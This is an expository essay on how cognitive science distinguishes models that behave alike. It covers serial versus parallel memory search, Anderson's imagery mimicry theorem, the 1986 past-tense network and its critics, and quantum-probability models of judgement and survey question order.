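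The equal slopes for "yes" and "no" are evidence about when the search stops, but not about whether the comparisons overlap, so they do not help to separate the models. In either model, if the search stopped as soon as it found the test digit, and the digit was equally likely to be at any place in the order of finishing, a "yes" would take (n + 1)/2 stages on average. If the search always ran to the end, a "yes" would take n stages.

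The two searches are not strongly equivalent, because one processes a single digit at a time and the other processes several at once. Yet they give the same answers with the same response times, and those times grow in the same way as the list gets longer. This growth pattern was the kind of evidence that was supposed to distinguish between models that give the same answers.

Townsend concludes from the straight line only that capacity is limited. A flat line would be good evidence of parallel search, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in exact proportion to the length of the list, which is implausible. He objects to calling a search serial whenever the line rises, because later researchers tend to forget that this was only a convention. He also stresses that the equivalence between serial and parallel models holds only for their mathematical descriptions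 of the times. A parallel machine made of wires or neurons still works differently from a serial one, so researchers can still try to discover which kind of search people use.

### Anderson's theorem about representations

John Anderson found a similar problem in the dispute over mental images. Psychologists such as Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn held that people store visual information in a form that has spatial properties and differs from the form they use for words. Their opponents, including Pylyshyn and Anderson himself, held that the mind stores both kinds of information as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false and follow fixed rules of formation.

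Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone cannot settle such a dispute, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that create, change and read it. A difference in those processes can offset a difference in the representation.

His proof starts with a model that has three processes. E encodes a stimulus as an internal state, T transforms this state into another, and D turns the result into a response. Let f be a function that translates every state of this model into a state of a second model with a different kind of representation, and let f⁻¹ translate back. The second model can then imitate the first as follows:

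- To encode a stimulus, it applies E and then f.
- To transform a state, it applies f⁻¹, then T, then f.
- To respond, it applies f⁻¹ and then D.

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the second model always gives the same response as the first. It also goes through a corresponding sequence of states.

For example, one model of a clock might store the minutes past the hour as a number, while another stores the angle of the minute hand, which is six degrees for every minute. To move the time forward by five minutes, the first model adds 5. If the hand is at 90 degrees, the second can convert the angle to 15 minutes, add 5, and convert the resulting 20 minutes back to 120 degrees. It can also add 30 degrees directly. Anderson stresses that converting back and forth only proves that an imitation exists, and that there is often a simpler one.

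The proof requires the translation between the models to be one-to-one, so that distinct states in one model are distinct in the other, and a computer must be able to carry it out in both directions. To match response times as well, the second model must translate back, apply T and translate forward in the time the first model takes for T alone, so its individual steps must be faster unless there is a shortcut. Knowledge of the brain could rule out such speeds, but Anderson thought that psychologists did not know enough about the brain to do this.

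Anderson applied the argument to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. A picture-like model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, which explains why a greater tilt takes longer. A propositional model lists the letter's lines, their lengths, the angles between them and the angle of the whole letter. It changes that last angle in small steps and takes just as long. Anderson argued that assuming small, slow changes of an angle is no more arbitrary than assuming small, slow rotations of a picture. This was his reply to the possible objection that a propositional model has no reason to change a number gradually.

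Other criteria might still favour one theory. A single propositional code for words and pictures would be simpler, because the same psychological laws could apply to both. Efficiency favours separate codes. Anderson noted that the programming language INTERLISP had separate formats for lists, arrays and strings of text, because storing everything as lists made some operations very slow. He found this a compelling reason to expect three codes in people. He doubted that either criterion could show what the codes are like, even if it showed how many there are.

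This did not make him pessimistic about psychology. A model that has equivalents can still make false predictions, and evidence against it also counts against all its equivalents. Since no model of imagery came close to explaining the existing data, he thought building one that did was more useful than choosing between pictures and propositions.

### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of his criticisms is that rival theories need not have states that correspond one-to-one, as the translation requires. For instance, if one theory stores the exact shade of every part of a scene and the other stores only "light" or "dark", no function can recover the shade from the word. The two theories will predict different behaviour whenever the exact shade matters. Anderson could add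 more detailed propositions until the translation worked, but he would then be defending a different theory.

Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, accepted that a representation and a process can be traded off against each other, but argued that a process invented to save a theory from one result must also work in other experiments, or it is merely ad hoc. In Pylyshyn's view, this leaves psychology no worse off than other sciences. Physicists, for example, could use a different concept of mass and still make correct predictions in a limited area if they changed their concept of force to compensate, but their theory would become less general.

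He also thought that the disagreement was really about whether the behaviour comes from the fixed architecture or from what people know, which his test of cognitive impenetrability was meant to determine. If people took longer to rotate an object in their minds when they imagined it as heavy, the explanation would be that they know how heavy objects move, not that some mental images weigh more than others.

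Pylyshyn applied the same reasoning to mental rotation. If the brain rotates a whole image in a single basic operation, the speed of rotation should not depend on what the person does with the image afterwards. He showed people a figure beside a smaller shape, with the two tilted 0, 35, 70 or 105 degrees apart. He told them to rotate the figure in their minds until it lined up with the shape, and then to say whether the shape was part of the figure. Some shapes should take longer to judge than others, but if rotation is a separate operation, the extra time for those shapes should be the same at every angle.

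In two experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on practice, the figure and the shape people were looking for. Rotation seemed faster when the shape was a "good" part of the figure. Pylyshyn concluded that people work through the figure piece by piece, in a way that depends on the comparison they have to make.

Pylyshyn's result is good evidence against a basic operation that rotates the whole image at a fixed speed before any comparison begins. It does not directly test cognitive impenetrability, because practice and the choice of shape are not beliefs or goals. It also does not rule out picture-like representations, because a theorist could propose a picture that people rotate in pieces. Pylyshyn allowed that some smaller operations might still be basic. He refuted one combination of representation and process, and according to Anderson a single experiment can do no more than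 that.

### Experiments that separate serial from parallel search

Sternberg's experiment varied the number of digits, so it could not distinguish a serial search from a parallel one that slows down as digits are added. Factorial experiments avoid this problem by keeping the number of items fixed and varying how hard each one is to compare with the test item. With two items, each either easy or hard, there are four conditions. The interaction contrast is the extra time from making one item hard when the other is hard, minus the extra time when the other is easy.

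Suppose that an easy comparison always takes 20 milliseconds and a hard one 60, and that the person has to complete both. The search times in milliseconds are then:

| Type of search | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 40 | 80 | 120 | (120 − 80) − (80 − 40) = 0 |
| Parallel, separate speeds | 20 | 60 | 60 | (60 − 60) − (60 − 20) = −40 |
| Parallel, shared capacity with reassignment | 40 | 80 | 120 | (120 − 80) − (80 − 40) = 0 |

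In the serial search, making an item hard always adds 40 milliseconds. In the parallel search with separate speeds, it adds nothing if the other item is already hard, because the person has to wait for that one too. The contrast is still negative when the times vary. For example, it is −10 milliseconds if they are exponentially distributed with means of 20 and 60 milliseconds.

The last row shows a limitation of factorial tests. They assume selective influence, meaning that making one item harder does not change how long the other takes. A parallel search that reassigns capacity violates this assumption, because the other item speeds up once the easy one finishes. If one item needs 20 milliseconds of work and the other 60, both run at half speed until the easy one finishes at 40 milliseconds, and the hard one then needs 40 more at full speed. The total is 80, the same as in a serial search.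 So although a negative contrast is evidence against serial search, a contrast of zero can come from either a serial search or a parallel one that reassigns capacity.

Townsend and Mario Fifić applied the factorial test to a version of Sternberg's task with five people in Belgrade. Each person memorised two nonsense syllables, such as "MAL" and "NAM", and then said whether a test syllable was one of them. Some syllables had similar consonants, which made them harder to tell apart. The analysis used only trials on which the right answer was "no", because a person has to reject both memorised syllables before giving that answer. Each person completed thousands of trials over many days, so Townsend and Fifić could analyse each person's data separately.

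They also calculated the contrast from the proportion of responses still to come at each moment, instead of from the average times, which produces a curve. If the search is serial, the curve should be negative at first and then positive, with equal areas below and above zero. If the search is parallel with separate speeds, the curve should never be positive. These predictions do not depend on the exact distribution of the comparison times.

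The results differed from person to person. One person's curves had the serial shape whether the delay before the test syllable was 0.7 or 2 seconds, and another's had the parallel shape at both delays. The other three switched from the serial shape at the short delay to the parallel shape at the long one. All the significant contrasts in average times were negative, ranging from −21 to −43 milliseconds. If Townsend and Fifić had averaged the five people's data, they would have found no interaction and concluded that everyone searched serially.

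At Sternberg's delay of two seconds, four of the five people appeared to search in parallel. But they were remembering two nonsense syllables, while Sternberg's participants remembered up to six digits, and five people are too few to show how common each kind of search is. The evidence is also weaker for serial search than for parallel search, because the tests on average times had little power to detect an interaction in the cases classed as serial. Those classifications therefore rest mainly on the shape of the curves.

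Another design, which Townsend describes, can distinguish serial search from many parallel models but not from all of them. Every item on display is a target, and people can respond as soon as they find one. Many parallel models predict faster responses with more targets, because any of the comparisons might finish early, while a serial search predicts no change. But a parallel search that divides a fixed total rate u among its comparisons also predicts no change, because the first comparison to finish takes 1/u on average however many are running.

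Interrupting the search is more promising. If people compare items feature by feature, a serial search that stops midway leaves at most one item partly processed, whereas a parallel search can leave several. When several are partly processed, people should confuse more than one item with similar ones on the same trial. This would distinguish an ordinary serial search from a parallel search that shares capacity between items, but it would not distinguish that parallel search from one that switches rapidly between items. When Townsend described the method, it had produced little evidence. One earlier study had found many visual confusions, but had not allowed for the single confusion per trial that a serial search can produce.

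### Sternberg's defence and evidence from the brain

Sternberg defended serial, exhaustive search in 2016, fifty years after his original paper. He argued that critics had often made seemingly minor changes to the procedure that produced different patterns of response times. Some showed the whole list at once, some shortened the delay before the test item, and some never repeated a test item, which lets people answer by judging how familiar it seems. In one experiment that showed the list all at once, two of the four participants had a slope for "no" nearly twice their slope for "yes", as expected if they stopped searching when they found a match. Sternberg thought such results showed that people can search in other ways, but were not evidence about his original task.

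He also found that some of the evidence against him was less precise than it had seemed. If people always check the whole list, even their fastest responses should usually be slower for longer lists. Critics claimed that the fastest responses hardly changed, and at least four publications printed the same graphs of one person's times. The graphs grouped the times into 50-millisecond intervals, so that person's fastest response could have been up to 50 milliseconds slower or faster for lists of six items than for lists of three.

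This is a strong reply to the claim that the original data contradict serial search, but a weaker one to the mimicry problem. If the evidence consists of total search times, it equally supports a parallel search that reassigns capacity, because the two models predict the same times.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that we cannot use response times to choose between models without assumptions about the brain. Suppose that problem A takes more steps than problem B according to one theory and fewer according to another, and that people take longer over A. A supporter of the second theory can still reply that the steps for B, though more numerous, happen in faster brain processes. Step counts predict response times only if each type of step corresponds to a type of brain process, and so takes about the same time whenever it occurs.

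The paper accepts that such an explanation would require an unlikely coincidence if person after person took longer over A. But it points out that we expect consistent times only because we already assume that the same mental step involves the same kind of brain process. Even with this assumption, comparing the times is straightforward only if A involves all the steps of B and some more. If the two problems involve entirely different steps, each theory also needs an account of which brain processes carry them out and how long those processes take.

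Under a serial account, Sternberg's task is the straightforward case, since searching four digits takes the same kind of step as searching two, repeated twice more. The straight line and nearly identical slopes in his two experiments are evidence, obtained without measuring the brain, that the step takes a stable amount of time. So the argument goes too far if it means that behaviour can never support an assumption about timing. But reaction times leave open whether the search is serial, and brain recordings could help by showing whether remembered items become active one after another or all together.

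Sternberg thought that discoveries about the brain since the 1960s had made serial search more plausible. In one proposal, the brain keeps a list in memory by repeatedly reactivating the items in rapid sequence, in time with the brain's electrical rhythms. A search could then make its comparisons as the items are reactivated. To test this idea, researchers have tried to change the rhythms, with electrical stimulation in one experiment and a series of clicks in another, to see whether memory span or search speed changed as predicted. Both experiments had only indirect evidence that the rhythms had changed.

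## A network that learned the English past tense

Sternberg had to work from response times because his students made hardly any mistakes, but children learning to talk make many, and the kinds of mistake change as they grow. The English past tense is the best-known case of researchers judging a model by such mistakes and the order in which they appear and disappear. Correct answers are little help in judging a model, because adults say "walked" and "went" whether they apply a rule, recall each form from memory or do something else.

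Psychologists describe three stages in how children learn the past tense. A young child first uses a few common past tenses correctly, such as "came", "went" and "looked", most of them irregular. Later the child knows many more verbs, most of them regular, and begins to say "comed" or "goed", and sometimes "camed" or "wented", for verbs the child used to get right. In the last stage, the child uses the correct forms again. The change is gradual, and a child in the middle stage may say both "went" and "goed" in one conversation.

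Children in the middle stage can also inflect words they have never heard. Jean Berko reported in 1958 that children who accepted "rick" as a verb tended to say "ricked" for the past. Children could hardly have copied "ricked" or "goed" from adults, so many researchers concluded that they learn a rule, "add -ed", and at first apply it too widely.

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that went through similar stages without any such rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular structure can be described with a rule even though no part of the honeycomb contains one. The structure comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

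### One matrix of weights

The network receives the sounds of a verb's stem, such as "come", and produces the sounds of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland coded each word by its runs of three sounds, counting each edge of the word as a sound, written #. "Came" has the sounds k, ay and m, so its runs are #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. They used runs because a code with one number for each sound would lose the order of the sounds, and "slit" and "silt" would have the same code.

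One number for every possible run would have required about two billion weights, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke the runs into features. Each feature combines one property of the first sound, one of the middle sound and one of the last. The run k-ay-m turns on 16 features. One of them is "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant", because k and m both block air through the mouth. Many other runs turn on the same feature, which helps the network treat similar verbs alike. To encourage this further, they also turned on most of the features that matched the run in the middle sound and one neighbour but not in the other.

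Each stem and each past tense is a vector of 460 ones and zeros, one for each feature. A matrix of 460 × 460 = 211,600 adjustable weights connects the two. For each output feature, the network adds up the weights from all the input features that are on and subtracts a threshold to get x. The output feature then comes on with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T)), where T sets the amount of randomness. This probability is 50% when x is zero and rises with x.

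All the weights start at zero. During training the network receives a stem, produces an output and compares it with the correct past tense, one feature at a time:

- If an output feature is off and should be on, the weights to it from the active input features each rise by 1, and its threshold falls by 1.
- If it is on and should be off, those weights each fall by 1, and its threshold rises by 1.
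- If it is right, nothing changes.

Suppose a network has three input features and two output features, T is 1, and all weights and thresholds are zero. A verb with the input (1, 0, 1) should give (1, 0), but by chance the network gives (0, 1). The first output feature's row of weights then changes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and its threshold falls to −1. The second output feature's row becomes (−1, 0, −1), and its threshold rises to 1. For the same verb, x is now 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 for the first output feature and −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for the second, so each has a 95% chance of being right.

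The network generalises through the features that verbs share. A second verb, (1, 1, 0), has one active feature in common with the first. Even without training on the second verb, x is 2 for the first output feature and −2 for the second, so the most likely output is again (1, 0).

If the second verb should instead give (0, 1), both features will probably be wrong. The corrections change the rows to (0, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) and return both thresholds to zero. Each feature of the second verb now has a 73% chance of being right. But the chance for each feature of the first verb has dropped from 95% to 73%, because both verbs use the same matrix.

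### From ten verbs to 420

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and went through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times.

After the first phase, the network did well on both regular and irregular verbs. When the new verbs were added, its performance on the common irregular verbs fell. For about twenty passes, regularised forms such as "gived" and "gaved" together fitted its output better than the correct forms did. The correct forms then fitted better again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

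The way the weights change explains both the fall and the recovery. Hundreds of regular verbs push the weights towards "-ed" and override what the network has learned about "give". But the weights change only after an error, so once the network gets most regular verbs right, the corrections come mainly from the exceptions. In a small demonstration with 17 patterns that followed a rule and one that broke it, the network got the exception wrong more than half the time after 40 passes, but nearly always got it right after 500.

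Rumelhart and McClelland then stopped the training and tested the network on 86 less common verbs that it had not been trained on, 72 regular and 14 irregular. More than 90% of the output features were correct. A separate program turned the features back into strings of sounds and gave each string a strength. Rumelhart and McClelland counted any string with a strength above 0.2 as a response. "Catch" produced "catched", and "weep" produced both "weeped" and "wept". For 48 of the regular verbs, the correct form was the only response.

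The network also sometimes left verbs that end in t or d unchanged, as preschool children tend to do. Children regularise verbs like "blow" and "know" most often and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least often, and the network showed a similar order early in its second phase. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child "need not figure out what the rules are", or even that there are any.

The match with "goed" calls for caution because the experimenters supplied the possible answers for the 420 training verbs. They calculated how well each of a few candidates, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", fitted the network's output. Letting the network respond freely throughout training would have taken an estimated three years of computer time.

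### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince tested the model at length in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), and praised it for being precise enough to test. They pointed out that the network gave a wrong form or no form at all for 24 of the 72 new regular verbs. It had no response for six verbs, including "jump" and "pump". "Mail" became "membled", "tour" became "toureder", and several verbs received the ending twice, as in "typeded". Pinker and Prince attributed these failures to the network having nothing that represents "any stem". A rule can add "-ed" to a verb whatever it sounds like, but the matrix only links particular sound features to other sound features, so it can fail on a verb that sounds unlike those it was trained on.

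Rumelhart and McClelland had already defended these results. The correct form was among the responses for 12 of the 24 verbs, most of the strangest forms were close to the 0.2 threshold, and an extra network to clean up the output might have removed many of them. Children also make mistakes, and those in Berko's study gave the regular form of her invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that the model must eventually match adults, who never fail to produce a past tense for "soak".

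The type of error matters more here than the number. A child who says "goed" is applying the regular ending too widely, but the network produced no answer for "jump", a regular verb, even after 190 passes through more than 300 regular verbs. This is good evidence that the network had not learned what children learn, although the program that turned features into words may be partly at fault.

The way the network codes sounds creates another difficulty. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning "straight", and "albalbal", meaning "ramrod straight". Both consist of the runs #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, so the network cannot distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt", which have the same sounds in a different order, share no runs. With this code, the network can also learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it can learn to leave every word unchanged,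 though no human language forms words by reversal. Rumelhart and McClelland claimed only that their code was good enough for the 500 most common English verbs. That is a fair defence of the simulation, but a theory of how children learn language must also apply to children who learn Oykangand.

Even with a perfect code for sounds, a network that receives only sounds must treat verbs that sound the same alike, although their past tenses can differ. The past tense of "ring" is "rang", but "wring" becomes "wrung", and "ring" in the sense of "surround" becomes "ringed". Similarly, "fly" usually becomes "flew", but a baseball player who hit a fly ball that was caught "flied out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly".

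We could add features for meaning, but Pinker and Prince argued that verbs with similar meanings should then tend to have similar past tenses. "Hit", "strike" and "slap" are close in meaning, but their past tenses are "hit", "struck" and "slapped". The objection is decisive against the 1986 network but weaker against networks in general, since a network could learn to give meaning little weight. McClelland and Patterson went further in their 2002 defense of networks, arguing that both the meaning and the sound of a verb affect regular inflection. They took this as evidence against a rule that applies to every stem regardless of its meaning or sound.

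### Where the learning curve came from

The dip in performance was the network's most striking resemblance to children, and Pinker and Prince traced it to the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first list and about 80% of the second, and the dip began exactly when the list changed. A different sequence of verbs could have produced almost any performance curve.

Rumelhart and McClelland had argued that children do experience a change of this kind. Children hear all sorts of verbs from the start, but perhaps they can learn the past tense of only the verbs they already know well. These are few and mostly irregular until the child's vocabulary suddenly grows.

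Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech. About half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent rise before the children began to regularise, and not always a burst of new vocabulary either. While one child, Eve, was making these errors, the adults she heard used irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones. The plural raises the same problem. Most common nouns are regular, so a child never goes through a period dominated by irregular plurals, yet one boy said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

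These records refute this network's explanation of the curve, but they do not rule out that another network could produce it. Pinker and Prince suggested that children at first store "go" and "went" as separate words, and start to regularise when they realise that one is the past tense of the other. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman later found that children switch back and forth between right and wrong forms of many irregular verbs, at a different rate for each verb, so there may be no single dip for a model to reproduce.

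A model with rules can also produce a dip. Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that proposes a rule for each change it meets, strengthens the rule with every further example and lets the rules compete. Suppose it has learned "speak, spoke" from one example, and this narrow rule fits "speak" with a score of 0.75. The rule that adds "-ed" starts with a fit of only 0.2 but gains strength from every regular verb. After two regular verbs it scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the learner still says "spoke", but after four it scores 0.8 and the learner says "speaked".

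The same applies to the order in which children master different groups of irregular verbs. Pinker and Prince calculated a rank correlation between the children's errors and the network's, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.77 for the first five passes of the second phase, but 0.31 and 0.14 in the next two periods. A count of how many verbs share each vowel change had a correlation of 0.71 with the children's errors. So this match is evidence that common patterns are easier to learn, which both kinds of model can accommodate.

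Forms like "ated" distinguish the explanations better. The network produces "ated" by blending, with some weights changing the vowel and others adding the ending. A child might instead mistake "ate" for the stem and add "-ed" to it. That child should also add other endings to "ate" and "went", and children do say "ating" and "wenting". The error should also disappear when the child is given the right stem. When Stan Kuczaj gave children the stem in a sentence about the future and asked for the past, errors like "ated" almost vanished. Blending predicts neither result, so the network reproduced this mistake by a different process from the one children seem to use.

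### Modern networks and invented verbs

Kirov and Cotterell (2018) argued in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* that researchers had judged neural networks by an outdated example. They trained a type of network that engineers had developed for machine translation. One part reads the sounds of the stem in order and builds a vector for each sound in its context. Another part produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the relevant parts of the stem at each step, until it produces a stop signal.

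This removes the problem with the runs of three sounds, because "albal" and "albalbal" are different sequences. The network also needs no hand-made list of sound features, because it learns its own. Kirov and Cotterell asked whether it applies the right changes to new verbs and whether its errors resemble human ones. They concluded that it "absolutely" does the first and often does the second, and that modern networks overcome most of the 1988 criticisms.

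The objection about "ring" and "wring" still applies to any network that receives only the sounds of a stem. Good performance on new verbs answers the claim that the 1986 network worked badly, but that claim was only part of the dispute. In a 1988 letter, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed that such networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. They wanted to know what people learn and how.

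Invented verbs are a good test of this because they have no correct past tense to memorise and people disagree about them. The past tense of "spling" might be "splinged", "splung" or "splang". A model of human inflection should score the forms that people prefer higher, and by similar margins.

Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater made this comparison in *Are We There Yet?* (2019), using Kirov and Cotterell's type of network. They trained it repeatedly from different random starting weights, and its agreement with people varied between runs. They then treated each run as one participant and combined the results, but the combined predictions still fitted the human data less well than those of an older rule-based model. Other training methods and measures did not change this conclusion.

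So a network can inflect real verbs almost perfectly and still be a poor model of how people extend the pattern. Because results vary between runs, one trained network that fits well is also weak evidence for that type of network as a whole. But the comparison does not show that people use rules, since a different network might fit better than either model.

Researchers have since studied similar questions in language models. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Valentin Hofmann, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) examined how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns, as in "available, availability" and "selfish, selfishness". This involves the same choice between a rule and similarity to known words as the past tense does, though it is word formation rather than inflection. They fitted a rule-based model and an analogy-based model to GPT-J's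 training text, then compared the two models' predictions with GPT-J's choices for invented adjectives.

Where English almost always uses one ending, the two models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well, so GPT-J's accuracy on those cases could not show which process it was using. Where English varies, the analogy-based model did much better. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often particular words had appeared in its training text, even for regular patterns, which a general rule would not predict. The result is about one language model and does not establish that people use analogy too.

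### Whether the network contains a rule

Kirov and Cotterell set this question aside by calling any system that picks up systematic patterns rule-governed. That definition covers the 1986 network, but it is so broad that it also covers a honeycomb. Rumelhart and McClelland denied that their network had rules because none is written down inside it. That standard is too strict, because an electronic adder has no written rule for addition either, but its circuits carry one out exactly.

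Pinker and Prince distinguished a network that implements rules from one that replaces them. In their simple example of the first kind, the weight from each input feature to the same output feature is 1 and every other weight is 0, so the network copies its input. "Output equals input" exactly describes what the matrix does, even though no component reads an instruction to copy. In a network that replaces rules, a rule only approximately summarises the behaviour, and we have to look at the weights and the training data to predict the exceptions.

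The 1986 network is closer to the second kind. The rule "add -ed to the stem" predicts most of its responses to new regular verbs, but not "membled" or the lack of any response to "jump". The network's structure is consistent with these errors, since a single matrix connects input to output, with no intermediate stage at which the network could represent the stem as a unit and then attach an ending to it.

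A rule in Pinker and Prince's sense should also serve more than one purpose. The last sound of a stem determines whether the past-tense ending sounds like t, as in "walked", or d, as in "jogged". The same pattern appears in "hooked" and "horned", adjectives made from nouns, and in the s and z sounds of "hawks" and "dogs". They argued that speakers learn this pattern once and use it everywhere, whereas a network built only for the past tense would have to learn it again for each new task.

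Pinker and Prince proposed that irregular forms come from memory and regular ones from a rule. Some patients have more trouble with one kind of verb than the other, which seems to support two separate mechanisms, but other researchers dispute those findings. Kirov and Cotterell could not say whether their network had developed two such mechanisms, because they could not interpret its internal computations.

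Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back after 25 years and found it unclear who had won the debate. They thought the model's lasting effect was to turn research towards the statistical patterns in language and away from abstract descriptions of what speakers know.

Correct answers cannot establish that a network with many layers has learned a general rule, since with enough examples it may get nearly every verb right by their similarity to verbs it has seen. Errors on unusual verbs can still be evidence against a rule. Better evidence for one would come from finding a part of the network that adds the ending whatever the stem, and showing that changing it alters the past tense of regular verbs but not "went". If the same change also affected the choice between s and z in plurals, that would suggest the network had learned one rule for both past tenses and plurals.

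## Judgement modelled as the projection of vectors

Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned the numbers in its matrix from examples. Models in quantum cognition also represent a mental state as a vector and change it with matrices, but they follow the rules of probability that physicists developed for quantum mechanics. Psychologists use these rules to model how people judge probabilities and answer survey questions. The models borrow only the mathematics, and Pothos and Busemeyer (2021) stress in *Quantum Cognition* that they assume nothing about quantum physics in the brain.

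One of the main problems these models address comes from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. More than 85% judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Classical probability theory doesn't allow this, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. People also make it about hair and eye colour, judging that a Scandinavian is more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair.

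### The Linda problem in a plane

Classical probability theory represents an event as a set of possibilities, such as all the imaginable Lindas who work in a bank. Quantum theory represents it as a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues used this idea to explain the conjunction fallacy and several related errors. Their model allows subspaces of any dimension, but lines in a plane are enough to show how it works.

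One line represents "feminist", and a line at right angles to it represents "not feminist". A second pair of perpendicular lines represents "bank teller" and "not a bank teller", with 50° between "feminist" and "bank teller". An arrow of length 1, called the state vector, represents a person's beliefs after reading about Linda. It lies 30° from "feminist" and 80° from "bank teller", so the "feminist" line is between the arrow and the "bank teller" line.

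To find the probability of an answer, we project the state vector onto the line for that answer by dropping a perpendicular from the vector's tip to the line. The length of the projection is the cosine of the angle between the vector and the line, and the probability is the square of that length. The lines for "yes" and "no" are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the two probabilities add up to 1. After an answer, the state vector moves onto the line for that answer and returns to length 1.

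The calculation for Linda is then:

- "Bank teller" on its own has a probability of cos² 80°, or about 0.03.
- "Feminist" has a probability of cos² 30°, or 0.75.
- After "feminist", the state vector is 50° from "bank teller", which now has a probability of cos² 50°, or about 0.41.
- "Feminist, then bank teller" has a probability of 0.75 × 0.41, or about 0.31.

The model assumes that people judge the two parts of a conjunction one after the other, starting with the more probable part. It therefore gives a probability of 0.31 for "feminist and bank teller" and 0.03 for "bank teller". Pothos and Busemeyer interpret this to mean that people find it hard at first to imagine Linda as a bank teller, but once they have accepted that she is a feminist, they may think that some feminists work in banks. In the opposite order, the model gives the conjunction a probability of 0.03 × 0.41, or about 0.01.

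These numbers violate the classical law of total probability, under which the probability of "bank teller" is the sum of the probabilities of "feminist and bank teller" and "not feminist and bank teller". The second is 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.15, so the sum is 0.46 instead of 0.03. The results differ because a person who considers only the bank teller question never settles whether Linda is a feminist, and the model then adds the two projections before squaring. The route through "feminist" contributes 0.557, and the route through "not feminist" contributes −0.383 because it points the opposite way along the "bank teller" line. Their sum is 0.174, which squared is 0.03. Physicists call this effect interference.

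People's choices sometimes violate the same law. In an experiment that Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe, people saw faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. When the faces were likely to be "bad guys", people attacked 69% of the time if this was their only decision, but 59% of the time if they first classified the face as good or bad. In another experiment, people played a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Only 3% cooperated when they knew that the other player had defected, and 16% when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they did not know, 37% cooperated, although the law requires a figure between 3% and 16%.

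Interference occurs only when two questions are incompatible, meaning that answering one can change the answer to the other. Compatible questions share one set of perpendicular axes, so the quantum rules give the same results as the classical rules. Pothos and Busemeyer cite evidence that people are more likely to treat questions as incompatible when the combination is unfamiliar or when people make little effort.

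### A prediction about question order

In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of them heard the question about Clinton first. Clinton did better when his name came second (57% said yes, compared with 50%), and Gore did worse (60%, compared with 68%). Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the combinations of answers among the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions:

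| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

The order changed how many people said yes to both questions and how many said no to both. But about 22% gave different answers to the two questions in either order (the sum of the middle rows). Wang and Busemeyer proved that the quantum model requires this proportion to be the same in both orders, which they call the QQ equality, for "quantum question".

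If the lines for "yes" to two questions are 50° apart in a plane, a person's second answer differs from the first with a probability of sin² 50°, or about 0.59. This probability is the same whichever question comes first and wherever the state vector starts.

The general proof works for subspaces of any dimension. Let A be the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace for "yes" to the first question, and B the matrix for "yes" to the second. The identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged, so I − A projects onto "no" to the first question. If s is the state vector, the probability of two yeses is the squared length of BAs. Projection matrices are symmetric, and projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once. The squared length therefore equals s · ABAs, where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

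The probability of two noes has the same form, with I − A and I − B in place of A and B. To get the probability of two matching answers, we add the matrices for the two cases:

ABA + (I − A)(I − B)(I − A)

Multiplying out the second term gives I − A − B + AB + BA − ABA. The two ABA terms cancel, which leaves:

I − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B does not change this expression, so the two answers are equally likely to match in either order, and therefore equally likely to differ.

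The equality doesn't include angles or a number of dimensions, so nobody can adjust it to fit a survey. It does assume that nothing except answering the first question changes a person's state before the second.

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on four Gallup polls and two experiments of their own. It held in three of the polls. In the fourth, interviewers asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and 34% of people gave different answers for the two players in one question order but 19% did in the other. Wang and Busemeyer argued that the model should fail here because the interviewers told people about each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, which violated the assumption. This is a reasonable exception, though the poll results were already public when they made it.

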